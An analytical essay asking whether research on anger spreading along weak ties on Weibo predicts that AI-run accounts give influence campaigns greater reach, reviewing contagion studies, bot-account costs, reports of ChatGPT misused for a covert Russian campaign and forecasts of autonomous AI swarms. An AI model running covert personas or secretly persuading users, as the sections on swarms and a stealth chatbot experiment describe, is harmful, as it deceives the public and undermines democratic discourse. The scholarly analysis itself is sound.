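# Anger, weak ties and AI-operated accounts: what emotional-contagion research predicts about the reach of automated influence campaigns

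## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Influence campaigns on social media try to put a message in front of many people, usually while hiding who is behind it. Until recently, people had to write the posts and run the accounts. AI software can now do both, which has raised the worry that anger posted from AI-run accounts will spread further than anger that people start. This is an inference from two premises. First, Fan, Xu and Zhao (2020) found in *Weak ties strengthen anger contagion in social media* that angry posts pass between loosely connected users more readily than joyful ones on Weibo, a Chinese platform much like Twitter. Second, AI-run accounts are cheap, and an operator can scatter them across a network.

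In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe groups of AI-controlled accounts that could plant a story in many separate communities, work from the edges of a network, and have effects that spread beyond their direct connections. They think such groups could operate at a speed and cost that human-run operations cannot match. This is a forecast, though, and they say that the harms depend on how platforms rank posts, moderate them and make money.

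The Weibo study compared anger with joy, so it can't by itself show that automated campaigns reach more people than human-run ones. People who run campaigns can post angrily too, so any help anger gets from weak ties would benefit both kinds of campaign. For automated campaigns to have an advantage, automation has to add something else, presumably through the number of accounts and their positions in the network.

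### One post, two groups of friends

Suppose five former colleagues all follow one another. One of them, Mira, posts an angry complaint about a rise in bus fares. The other four see it, and two of them, Jo and Tom, share it. Jo's share reaches nobody new, because only the other four colleagues follow Jo. Tom has one other follower, Petra, who met him once at a wedding and rarely reacts to his posts. Petra shares the complaint with five neighbours, none of whom has heard of Mira.

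Mira's account is the seed, the account that first publishes a post. The chain of shares that follows (Jo's, Tom's and Petra's) is the cascade. Reach is the number of real people who see the post, whether or not it changes their minds. Here the reach is ten: four colleagues, Petra and five neighbours. If two of the neighbours were automated accounts, the reach would be eight.

Researchers usually have to reconstruct a cascade partly by guesswork, since platforms seldom release data on who saw what. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), a study of the crowd-written notes on X, treats the original post as the root of a tree and attaches each repost to the account that had shared the post most recently among those the reposter followed. The depth of the tree is the longest path from the root to any repost, and its breadth is the largest number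 of reposts at one level. If Tom shared because of Mira's original, the bus-fare cascade has a depth of two and a breadth of two. But if Jo shared a minute before Tom, the rule attaches Tom to Jo and gives the same cascade a depth of three and a breadth of one.

Emotional contagion is a change in one person's emotion, or in how they express it, caused by exposure to someone else's emotion. If Petra was calm about bus fares and became angry on reading the complaint, that was emotional contagion. The post could also spread without contagion, if Petra was already furious and simply shared it.

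Tie strength is how close two users are. On social media, researchers measure it by the contacts two users share, whether they repost each other, or how often either reposts the other. Jo and Tom share three contacts, while Tom and Petra share none and hardly interact. The link between Tom and Petra is a weak tie, and it was the only link through which the complaint could spread beyond Mira's group.

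### Why messages leave a group through weak ties

Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), a sociology paper about offline life, defines the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the tie, how much they confide in each other and the services they do for each other.

If a person, A, is close to both B and C, then B and C will probably get to know each other, because A's time with one tends to overlap with A's time with the other. Close friends also tend to be alike, so B and C probably resemble each other, and it is uncomfortable to be on bad terms with a good friend's good friend. It should therefore be rare for A to have strong ties to both B and C while B and C remain strangers. Granovetter supposed, as a deliberate exaggeration, that this never happens.

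A tie is a bridge if it is the only path between two people. If A has strong ties to both B and C, then by the supposition B and C know each other. A message can then go from A to C to B, so the tie between A and B is not a bridge. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong tie, which is unlikely in a network of any size. Bridges are therefore almost always weak ties, though plenty of weak ties are not bridges. In a large network there is nearly always some other path, so Granovetter extended the argument to "local bridges", ties without which a message would have to take a long detour.

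If people tell a rumour only to their close friends, who do the same, many of them hear it two or three times, as Mira's colleagues did when Jo shared the complaint. If people also become a little less keen to pass a rumour on at each retelling, one that moves along strong ties will probably die out within a few cliques, while one that moves along weak ties gets further.

The argument depends on that second supposition more than it seems to. Granovetter conceded in a footnote that if the rumour didn't fade, the whole population would eventually hear it, whichever ties it used, because few real networks contain groups completely cut off from the rest. Weak ties would then only make it arrive sooner. The argument was also mostly deductive. Granovetter noted that studies of how ideas spread had almost never traced the paths from person to person.

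One of Granovetter's examples shows that something can start at the edges of a network and still come to spread quickly, at least among people who share a workplace. In a textile plant in the American South, workers who believed that an insect had bitten them became nauseous, numb and weak, and the outbreak eventually shut the plant. The first to fall ill were isolates, people whom almost no co-worker named as a friend. The symptoms later reached better-connected workers and spread faster from there.

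Two of Granovetter's simplifications matter for automated accounts. He assumed that ties are mutual, but following someone on social media is often one-way. He also counted negligible ties as absent, such as those with a nodding acquaintance on the same street or the vendor who sells someone a morning paper. By that standard, an account that nobody has ever answered may have no tie to its audience, so scattering such accounts does not obviously give them weak ties.

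### Three meanings of "outrun"

A campaign can outrun another in at least three ways, and they can come apart.

A burst of emotional posts can grow faster. Fan and colleagues measured this as the average growth rate between the moment a burst starts to grow and the moment it peaks.

It can reach more people in total. Fan and colleagues use a related measure, coverage, which is the number of users in their simulation who end up with the emotion. Reach is broader because it also includes people who see a post and scroll on.

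Or it can reach more people per dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human-seeded campaign costs $20,000 and reaches 200,000 people fairly evenly over a week, while an automated one costs $500 and reaches 10,000 people, nearly all of them in the first hour. The automated campaign grows faster at the start and costs five cents per person reached instead of ten, but it reaches a twentieth as many people. Whether it "outran" the other depends on which meaning is used, so later sections specify the meaning.

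The case for automation looks strongest on cost, though published prices cover only part of what a campaign spends. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan over the year to July 2025. Buying a verification does not guarantee a usable account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% of the time with another. Political text is also cheap to produce, but Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, point out that this does not establish the cost of a complete campaign. Cost should also be measured against reach, since $100 spent on a thousand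 accounts buys no reach if no real person sees them.

None of these measures shows whether people changed their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income for eight weeks moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Four in ten people assigned to the covert chatbot never received its message, and users whose earlier chats had offered more openings for it had more than twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded. Reach covers only whether people receive a message, so a campaign might reach many people and change almost nobody's opinion.

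### Who writes and publishes the posts

On an automated account, AI software writes and publishes the posts with little human involvement. The University of Cambridge article mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations. In an AI-assisted campaign, people are in charge and use AI for some of the work, such as writing or translation. In a human-seeded campaign, people write and publish the first posts.

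The 2016 Twitter operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency is a well-known human-seeded campaign, but it is a low benchmark. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, Schroeder and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. An automated campaign could do better than this and still have little effect.

Most recent cases are only partly automated. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who prompted ChatGPT, in Russian, for posts and comments promoting a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. The posts appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Software wrote them, but people chose the purpose and the targets, and the institute's website consisted largely of articles copied from elsewhere, so the campaign counts as AI-assisted. This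 seems to be the usual pattern, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes threat actors as typically combining AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

The 2026 paper by Schroeder and colleagues sets out a ladder with four levels of automation:

- People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
- Many synthetic personas post in a coordinated way, and people still direct most of what they do.
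- AI agents adjust their messages and targets to the response they get, with less supervision.
- Agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves, which the paper treats as speculative.

It reports no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and it predicts that mixed human and AI operations will come first. This makes the inference hard to test on real campaigns, because the inference is about automated accounts and most of the field evidence is about people using AI tools.

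### What has to hold

For the inference to go through, each of these has to be true:

1. Angry posts pass along weak ties more readily than other posts do. The Weibo result supports this for anger against joy, on one platform.

2. Seeing an angry post causes people to share it. If the people who share were already angry about the same event and would have posted anyway, extra seeds add little.

3. One source is enough. Researchers call this simple contagion. In complex contagion people usually share only after seeing something from several sources, and an operator who scatters accounts thinly has then put them in the wrong places.

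4. Real people see what the automated seeds post. A ranking system, the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees, may show a new account's posts to almost nobody. In the Burke Institute campaign, OpenAI found that typical posts got few views.

5. The accounts survive long enough for real users to carry the post across a weak tie or two. An account that lasts an hour might still win on early growth, but it has little time to build reach unless people have already taken the post up.

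## What the Weibo studies found about anger and weak ties

The evidence that angry posts cross weak ties more readily than joyful ones comes from one research team at Beihang University, which released several papers on Weibo between 2013 and 2020. For the 2020 paper, Fan and colleagues collected 11,753,609 posts that 92,176 users published between September 2014 and March 2015, along with the record of who followed whom. A classifier sorted the emotional posts into joy, anger, disgust and sadness. For each repost of an angry or joyful post, the team measured the strength of the tie between the reposter and the user the post came from. They left out disgust and sadness, which had shown little sign of spreading in their earlier work.

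### Measuring the ties

The team measured tie strength in three ways. One is the proportion of common friends, which for users i and j is

c / (kᵢ − 1 + kⱼ − 1 − c)

The number of contacts the two users share is c, and kᵢ and kⱼ are their total numbers of contacts. Subtracting 1 from kᵢ and from kⱼ leaves out the two users themselves, and subtracting c keeps shared contacts from being counted twice. The formula gives the fraction of the pair's other contacts that they share. In the bus-fare example, Jo has four contacts and Tom has five, and they share three, so the strength of their tie is 3 / (3 + 4 − 3) = 0.75. Tom and Petra share no contacts, so the strength of their tie is 0.

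Reciprocity is the share of reposts that run along two-way links, which are assumed to involve more trust. Retweet strength is the number of earlier reposts between two users.

Angry reposts occurred between users with weaker ties than joyful reposts did on all three measures, with p-values near zero. In a dataset this large, though, even a tiny difference can produce such a p-value. The test also assumes that every repost is an independent observation, but thousands of them may be reposts of the same post.

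On the common-friends measure, a popular account has weak ties with nearly everyone. If an account has 10,000 contacts and one of its followers has 100, the strength of their tie can't exceed about 0.01, even if all the follower's other contacts follow the account too. A fan who reads everything a singer posts therefore counts as having a weak tie to the singer. Reciprocity has a similar problem, since famous people rarely follow back. The count of earlier reposts avoids this problem, and angry reposts scored lower than joyful ones on that measure too, which makes the result more convincing.

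A bigger gap is that the team measured only reposts. To tell whether people are readier to share anger than joy from a near-stranger, we would also need to know how many posts of each kind they saw and ignored. Suppose people repost 1% of whatever they see, regardless of its mood. If news accounts publish most of the angry posts and friends publish most of the joyful ones, angry reposts will still involve weaker ties than joyful ones.

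### What the emotion labels pick up

*Anger Is More Influential than Joy* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2014) describes this type of classifier in detail. Students sorted 95 popular emoticons by emotion, using each emoticon's image and about 50 words that often appeared with it. The team then used about 3.5 million posts containing one of these emoticons to count how often each word appeared with each emotion. For the roughly 95% of posts without emoticons, the classifier combines the counts for all the words in the post and picks the most probable emotion. Its average precision was 64.3%, so about one label in three was wrong.

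If the classifier's errors are random, they mix angry and joyful posts together, and the real gap in tie strength is larger than the measured one. Errors that depend on the topic would be worse. In the 2014 study, the typical words in angry reposts included "government", "bribery" and "demolition". A classifier that relies on words may well label a calm report about a bribery case as angry, and news reports probably pass between strangers more often than birthday wishes do. Some of the weak-tie result could then reflect how news spreads rather than how anger spreads.

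The classifier also had no category for fear or anxiety, because too few emoticons clearly expressed fear, so it presumably labelled some anxious posts as angry. This matters because a later study of another Chinese platform, WeChat, found that anxiety and anger have opposite effects on how far an article spreads.

### Similar moods and recent exposure

In the 2014 study, Fan and colleagues instead measured how similar connected users were in mood. They used posts from April to September 2010 and linked two users only if the pair had reposted or mentioned each other often enough, which left 9,868 users and 19,517 links. For each user, they calculated the fraction of posts that were angry, joyful, sad or disgusted, then correlated these fractions between linked users. The correlation was higher for anger than for joy, and below 0.15 for sadness. When they randomly shuffled the moods among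 users, the correlations disappeared.

The correlations also grew when the team required more interaction before counting two users as linked, reaching about 0.5 for anger. The users who interacted most were also the most alike in their anger. This is compatible with the weak-tie result, because close contacts can be similarly angry overall while a particular angry post still reaches people who hardly know the author.

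When the preprint came out, Christo Wilson, a Northeastern University researcher who also analyses Weibo, told BBC News (*Online anger 'spreads faster than joy' on Weibo*) that the study showed angry accounts grouping together but didn't show information spreading beyond the group. He called the claim that it did "too strong". The 2020 paper partly addresses this objection by following reposts from one user to another instead of comparing users' moods. Neither paper can rule out that connected users get angry about the same news independently.

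An earlier version of the 2020 paper, *Higher contagion and weaker ties mean anger spreads faster than joy* (Fan, Xu and Zhao, 2018; first released in 2016), comes closer to testing whether anger follows exposure. It compares the average mix of emotions in the posts users received shortly before posting anything with the average mix they received before posting something angry. In the hour before an angry post, the share of angry posts they received was about 2.1 percentage points higher than usual. This was the largest rise for any of the four emotions, and it was smaller further back in time.

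They then tried to count how many posts exposure had influenced. An angry post counted as "influenced" if the mix of emotions in the posts its author had just received was closer to the typical mix before an angry post than to the typical mix before a joyful, sad or disgusted one. When the window for received posts was longer than four hours, more than half of angry posts met this test, and a smaller share of joyful posts met the equivalent test for joy.

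This measure is much weaker than its name suggests. The typical mixes differ by only a couple of percentage points, so a small change in what someone received can change which one is closest. As the window lengthens, the rise in exposure before angry posts gets smaller, while the proportion of "influenced" posts gets larger. The team attributes this to users seeing more posts in a longer window. Another explanation may be that a longer window gives a better picture of whom a user follows, and that people who follow angry accounts tend to be angry themselves. The 2020 version drops the exposure analysis and removes the claim that anger has "higher contagion" from the title.

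### How the spreading model works

To see whether weaker ties would speed anger up, Fan and colleagues simulated an emotion spreading through Weibo's network of followers. One random user, the seed, starts with the emotion. Anyone who has it can pass it to a neighbour who doesn't, and the chance that user i passes it to neighbour s is

p = γ · wᵢₛ^α / Σₙ wᵢₙ^α

- wᵢₛ is the strength of the tie between i and s.
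- α (alpha) sets how much tie strength matters. Above 0, strong ties are more likely to carry the emotion. Below 0, weak ties are. At 0, all ties are equally likely to.
- Σₙ wᵢₙ^α adds up the same quantity for all of i's neighbours, so the fraction is one tie's share of the total.
- γ (gamma) is how contagious the emotion is overall.

Suppose a user has two contacts, with tie strengths of 0.4 and 0.1. Because 0.4 is four times 0.1, the strong tie is 4^α times as likely as the weak one to carry the emotion. With γ at 0.6, the value the team used when fitting the model, the chances are:

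| α | What it stands for | Chance over the 0.4 tie | Chance over the 0.1 tie | Strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Fastest simulated spread | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 to 2 |
| 0 | Tie strength makes no difference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | Best fit for anger | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.15 to 1 |
| 0.4 | Best fit for joy | 0.38 | 0.22 | 1.74 to 1 |

The team estimated α for anger and joy by comparing simulations with real reposts. For each emotion, they took the range of tie strengths along which the real reposts had travelled and found the α at which the simulated emotion spread along the most similar range. The table shows the values for the common-friends measure. The team summarized their results as 0 to 0.1 for anger and 0.3 to 0.5 for joy.

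Tie strength made almost no difference to where anger spread, and the slight difference favoured strong ties. Anger leaned towards weak ties only in comparison with joy. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this when describing the fits, writing that anger spreads at random or with a slight preference for friends. But they titled the paper *Weak ties strengthen anger contagion* and refer elsewhere to "anger's preference for weak ties", which overstates what they found. The simulated spread was fastest at an α of about −0.5, where the weaker tie in the example is twice as likely to carry the emotion, and their fitted value for anger isn't close to that.

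For very weak ties, the difference between anger and joy can still be large. A tie with a strength of 0.4 would be about 11 times as likely to carry joy as one with a strength of 0.001, but only 1.8 times as likely to carry anger.

On the other hand, most ties on Weibo are weak, so most of the spread crosses weak ties whatever the emotion. Only 8.3% of the follower links in the data were mutual. Suppose a user has one tie of strength 0.4 and nine of strength 0.1. The nine weak ties carry 89% of what the user passes on at anger's α, and 84% at joy's α. A campaign that posted something cheerful instead of angry would lose little of its access to weak ties, at least for a user like this one.

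The model also leaves out the size of an account's audience. The two chances in each row of the table add up to γ, here 0.6, as they would for any user, because the fractions for all of a user's ties add up to 1. So before any neighbours have caught the emotion, a user passes it to an average of 0.6 people per step, whether they have two contacts or 10,000. On Weibo, a popular account's post goes out to all its followers and usually collects more reposts. Because the model omits this advantage, it overstates the relative reach of seeds with small audiences, which many automated accounts are likely to have.

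The formula also has trouble with ties between people who share no contacts. If w is the common-friends measure, the tie between Tom and Petra has a strength of 0. With α above 0, that tie can never carry anything, even though it was the only way the bus-fare complaint could leave Mira's group. With α below 0, the formula divides by zero. Fan and colleagues don't explain how they handled such ties.

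### When the simulated spread stops

The team report that weak ties help an emotion reach more users and spread faster. In their simulations, the number of users reached stays about the same for any α below 0 and drops quickly as α rises from 0 to 1. Anger, with an α of 0.1, would already reach close to the maximum number of users. A stronger preference for weak ties would make it spread faster but reach few additional users.

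The significance of the result on numbers reached depends on when the simulations end. In a standard model of this type, people who catch the emotion keep it and go on exposing their neighbours. Everyone connected to the seed eventually catches it, so the final number is the same for every α. Granovetter conceded something similar about rumours that never fade. Because the team's numbers vary with α, something must have stopped the simulations early. But the paper gives no stopping rule or number of steps. The closest it comes is a passing remark that diffusion happens only once on each connection.

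Suppose this means that each tie gets a single chance to transmit the emotion. With γ at 0.6, the seed passes the emotion to at most 0.6 users on average, they pass it to at most 0.36 more, and so on. The average cascade then can't exceed 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 users, including the seed. That is far too small to produce the growth curves in the paper, so it seems more likely that each tie gets repeated chances and that the simulations stopped after some fixed time. In that case, a faster emotion would have reached more users by the time the simulations stopped, so the model would support a claim about early growth but provide little evidence about total reach.

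### An explanation without any preference

The same team also built a model in which anger crosses weaker ties even though nobody prefers weak ties at all. In the simulation by Fan, Xu and Zhao (2017), in *An agent-based model for emotion contagion and competition in online social media*, each user has a screen that holds the 20 latest messages from the accounts they follow. A user reposts a message if

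s · e^(c − 1) > τ

where s is the strength of the tie to whoever posted it, c is the correlation of that emotion between connected users (0.41 for anger and 0.35 for joy), and τ (tau) is a threshold. A strong tie and a highly correlated emotion both make a repost more likely.

The team estimate that τ is between 0.05 and 0.08 on Weibo. At 0.06, a joyful message needs a tie strength of about 0.115 to spread, and an angry one needs about 0.108. Ties between those values carry anger but not joy, and this narrow band is enough to lower the average strength of the ties that carry anger. Weaker ties carry neither. In this model, nobody reposts a message from someone with whom they share no contacts, so anger would not help an account that has no contacts in common with the users it is trying to reach.

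Anger's lower bar for spreading also mattered less than the number of angry posts people wrote. On the real Weibo, 39.1% of emotional posts were joyful and 19.2% were angry. When Fan and colleagues ran the simulation with these proportions, joy had more posts and more users than anger at every threshold they tried. Mostly angry users outnumbered mostly joyful ones only when joy's lead among new posts was below about 10 percentage points. An operator with many accounts could narrow that lead by publishing more angry posts, but only in the feeds of people who follow those accounts.

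### Bursts of posts about real events

The team's only comparison of speed from real events, rather than simulations, covers more than 600 bursts of posts on Weibo, with about 40 million posts in all. Each burst counted as an angry event if more than 60% of its emotional posts were angry, and as a joyful one if more than 60% were joyful. That gave 37 angry events and 200 joyful ones.

Fan and colleagues divided each event's average hourly growth from take-off to peak by its peak size. The average was 0.027 for angry events and 0.020 for joyful ones, so angry events grew about 35% faster relative to their peaks. Because dividing by the peak removes differences in size, a burst of a thousand posts can score as high as a burst of a million. The comparison therefore measures early growth and can't show that anger reached more people.

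The 2016 version adds a second measure, 1 divided by the number of hours from take-off to peak. Fan and colleagues give averages of 0.018 for angry events and 0.014 for joyful ones, a gap of about 29%. Oddly, these are lower than the growth figures. A burst can't gain more than its whole peak size between take-off and peak, so for any single event the growth figure should be the smaller of the two. The team may have averaged the two measures differently, so the ratios of anger to joy are safer to rely on than the numbers themselves. They report no margin of error for either measure, which is a concern with only 37 angry events.

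The gap could also come from differences between the events themselves. The study's example of an angry event is a celebrity scandal, and its example of a joyful one is a national holiday parade. A scandal breaks without warning, but people know the date of a parade in advance, so posts about it can build up slowly beforehand. That would make the growth in joyful posts look slow even if joyful and angry posts passed from person to person at the same rate. A fairer test would compare scandals with happy surprises, such as an unexpected win in a big match.

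The 2016 version also fitted the spreading model to the growth curves of these events. Negative values of α were more common among angry events than joyful ones, and the team concluded that α should be negative for angry bursts. This is hard to reconcile with the α of 0.1 they later found for anger. The later value is probably the better estimate because it comes from the ties that reposts crossed, while the event fits estimate α indirectly from the shape of the growth curve. Since values around −0.5 produce the fastest spread in the model, a fast burst will tend to get a negative α whatever ties it used.

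### Evidence from other platforms

All of these findings come from one platform, and the tie-strength result is based on about six months of posts. Fan and colleagues note that people express emotion differently in different cultures and suggest testing Twitter next. Studies from 2026 test parts of the argument elsewhere, but none repeats the comparison of tie strengths for angry and joyful reposts.

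Vent is a social network on which users label each post with their own emotion, so researchers don't need a classifier. Takahashi and Tsugawa (2026), in *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent*, ran almost the same exposure analysis there on 1,035,304 posts. Every emotion they studied, including anger, was more common than usual in the three hours before a user posted it. Positivity, which covers labels such as "hopeful" and "determined", rose most, to 1.607 times the baseline, followed by surprise at 1.283 times. This result doesn't support the claim that anger is the most contagious emotion. It doesn't show that positivity is more contagious than anger either, because positivity and surprise were the two rarest of the seven emotions, and a small absolute change in a rare emotion produces a large ratio. Takahashi and Tsugawa didn't compare strong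 ties with weak ones.

*Tied In on TikTok* (Bickham, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured tie strength by the number of comments two users had exchanged. Most of the data concerned eating disorders, but there was also a comparison set of 37,530 videos on other topics. In both sets, pairs who had exchanged more comments were more positive and less negative with each other. This partly matches the Weibo pattern, since negativity was most common between people who had barely interacted. But a hostile comment to a stranger doesn't spread a post to anyone new. The pattern may also arise because people stop talking to those who were rude to them, and Bickham and colleagues mention selective engagement as a possible explanation.

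The study that comes closest to examining a deliberate campaign is about ragebait, posts that people write to provoke anger. In *From Detection to Characterization*, Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find ragebait in Japanese posts on X from October 2022 to June 2023. It flagged 1,118,931 of about 17.4 million posts. Once follower counts were accounted for, ragebait gained reposts only slightly faster than other posts after the first hour. It gained replies and quote posts clearly faster, and many of these were hostile. Anger appeared in 35.5% of the quote posts about ragebait, against 6.4% of those about other posts. A quote post can still bring the original to new readers, though often with an objection added. Qi and colleagues cite the Weibo paper on weak ties but don't test whether ragebait spreads across such ties.

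The strongest evidence against the Weibo result comes from WeChat. In *Emotions in Online Content Diffusion*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2020) tracked 387,486 randomly chosen articles shared by more than six million people. Angrier articles spread more through strong ties, were shared by people with fewer friends, and produced smaller, narrower cascades. Yu and colleagues used statistical controls and an instrumental-variable method to separate the effect of anger from that of the topic or publisher. This is a more serious attempt to find causes than anything in the Weibo papers. In the journal version, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) again found that anger reduced spread, as did joy, while anxiety, love and surprise increased it. Yu suggests, in Texas McCombs' *Only Some Emotions Help Posts Go Viral*, that people may hold back from sharing anger because it can seem too aggressive.

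Differences between the two platforms could explain part of the disagreement. The WeChat sample included long articles, and people on WeChat mostly share with contacts who have accepted them, whereas anyone on Weibo can follow a stranger. Someone who would repost an angry stranger on Weibo may not want to show the same anger to colleagues and relatives. Weibo is therefore probably the better guide to which ties anger can spread across on an open network such as X. If a campaign instead depends on people forwarding articles to their own contacts, the WeChat result suggests that anger may not help and may even reduce the campaign's reach.

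## Does anger itself spread, or do angry people share the same posts?

When Petra reads the complaint about bus fares, she may feel angry. She may also express anger in a post or a sharp reply, or forward the complaint to her neighbours. Researchers have called all three "contagion", but only forwarding directly adds to the complaint's reach. If Petra writes her own post about bus fares, her neighbours read that instead, and it may leave out what Mira wanted to say.

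Any of these can happen without the others. Petra might calmly forward the complaint because her neighbours take the bus. Wording is also an unreliable guide to feeling. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* describes a survey in which Twitter users reported how outraged they were when they posted, and other people judged their outrage from the tweets. The readers consistently thought the users were more outraged than the users had reported.

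A post that makes people angry also differs from one written in anger. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a review of psychological research, cites one study in which fake news associated with more anger spread further, and another in which angry wording made readers sceptical. An operator who fills posts with furious language may therefore get fewer shares than one who calmly reports something infuriating.

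### Two strangers and one news story

Suppose Ben follows Ana, whom he has never met, because they both cycle to work. At 9:00 the city announces that it will remove a bike lane, and at 9:10 Ana posts angrily about it. Ben hasn't read her post, but he hears the news on the radio and posts angrily at 9:30. To a researcher who has only the posts and the follower link, anger seems to have passed from Ana to Ben along a weak tie.

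The explanation is partly that Ben follows Ana because they are alike, which researchers call homophily, and partly that the same event angered them both. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes both as problems in nearly all research on contagion in social networks.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show why homophily is so hard to remove. Applied to Ana and Ben, their argument has three steps:

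1. Ana's angry post is evidence that she cares about cycling.
2. Because people tend to follow others like themselves, it is also evidence that Ben cares about cycling.
3. If Ben cares about cycling, he is more likely to post angrily about the bike lane.

Ana's post therefore predicts Ben's, even though it had no effect on him. Controlling for Ben's earlier posts doesn't fix this. Unless researchers make strong assumptions, they have to measure every relevant trait that affects what people post, or every relevant trait that affects whom they follow. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics. Even with that matching, the effect of an unmeasured trait that shaped users' friendships and behaviour could be mistaken for influence.

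Some researchers have tried to tell influence from similarity by studying one-way ties. If Ben follows Ana but she doesn't follow him, influence should make his posts track hers more closely than hers track his. Shalizi and Thomas built a simulation with no influence and found that this asymmetry could still appear, for instance if people with many followers differ in certain ways from the people who follow them.

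Shalizi and Thomas illustrate why the distinction matters with the old question of whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Stopping Joey helps protect Ian only if Joey's example influences Ian. Similarly, extra angry accounts do little for a campaign if everyone is reacting only to the city's announcement.

Studying reposts avoids part of the problem, because people can only repost something that reached them. But the Weibo reposts can't establish that anger made those posts spread.

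### What the Facebook experiment tested

Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly changing what people see. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, did this with the News Feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for one week in January 2012. Some users' feeds left out a proportion of friends' posts that contained positive words, and other users' feeds left out a proportion of those that contained negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts chosen without regard to emotion.

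The team then counted emotional words in the users' own status updates. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 10 fewer positive words per 10,000, and 4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote about 7 fewer negative words per 10,000, and 6 more positive ones. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% less overall, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% less.

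Random assignment rules out homophily and shared events as explanations, because both groups had similar friends and lived through the same week. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exposure slightly changes what people express. It is much weaker evidence about angry campaigns, because the team grouped anger with all other negative emotions, did not compare close friends with distant ones, and did not measure whether people forwarded anything. The team also tested the effect of removing friends' posts, not of adding strangers' posts as a campaign does.

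Outside researchers can rarely run such experiments, and Facebook's experiment drew criticism. Inder Verma, then editor-in-chief of the journal that published it, issued an expression of concern that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

Researchers can use rain to study influence without altering anyone's feed. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rainfall changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. Rain in one city shouldn't directly affect the mood of someone in a dry one, so the friends' posts probably changed because of what they read. This again supports some influence on expression, but the finding isn't specific to anger.

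Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed 3,800 Twitter users for a week in September 2014. For each tweet a user wrote, they collected the tweets that the user's feed had received in the previous hour. Negative tweets made up 21.6% of the feed before a user wrote a negative tweet, compared with a baseline of 17.3%. Positive tweets made up 38.9% of the feed before a user wrote a positive tweet, compared with 34.4% at baseline.

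These gaps of more than 4 percentage points describe what people had seen before they posted, so they can't be compared directly with the much smaller Facebook effects, which measure how much people's own writing changed.

The baseline is also a problem, because Ferrara and Yang drew it at random from a pool of all users' incoming tweets. Someone who follows gloomy accounts and always tweets gloomily therefore adds to the gap, even if the incoming tweets have no influence. A stricter test would compare each user's feed before negative tweets with the same user's feed at other times. Ferrara and Yang acknowledge that homophily may affect their results. The Weibo team's exposure analysis used a similar method, so it has the same weakness.

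### Which articles people forward

Even if a post changes readers' moods, that adds no reach unless they also forward it. Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, argue that forwarding depends on arousal, meaning how much an emotion prepares the body for action. Sharing is an action, so high-arousal emotions such as anger, anxiety and awe should encourage it, while sadness, which has low arousal, should discourage it.

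Berger and Milkman tested this on all 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page between late August and the end of November 2008. About 20% made the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Coders rated a random sample of 2,566 articles for anger, anxiety, awe and sadness, among other qualities. One article that scored high on anger was headlined "What Red Ink? Wall Street Paid Hefty Bonuses". Berger and Milkman controlled for where each article had appeared and for how long, how famous its author was, and how useful, interesting and surprising it was.

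Articles that evoked anger, anxiety or awe were more likely to make the list, and sad ones were less likely to. In separate experiments, Berger and Milkman varied the emotion directly and traced its effect on sharing to arousal. This supports the idea that anger encourages forwarding, but awe does too. Overall, positive articles were also shared more than negative ones. *The Secret to Online Success*, a summary of the research in Scientific American, ranks awe and wonder above both anger and sadness.

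The result also provides little evidence about weak ties, because the readers seem to have shared articles mostly with people they knew well. When Berger and Milkman asked 343 readers with whom they had last shared an article, 42% named friends, 40% relatives, 10% colleagues and 7% others. The WeChat study also covered articles that people passed to their contacts, but it found that anger reduced spread. Anxiety, however, increased sharing in both studies.

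### The dispute over moral-emotional words

Much of the later research has looked at wording. For *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted a word as moral-emotional if it appeared in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words, as "hate" does. Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change.

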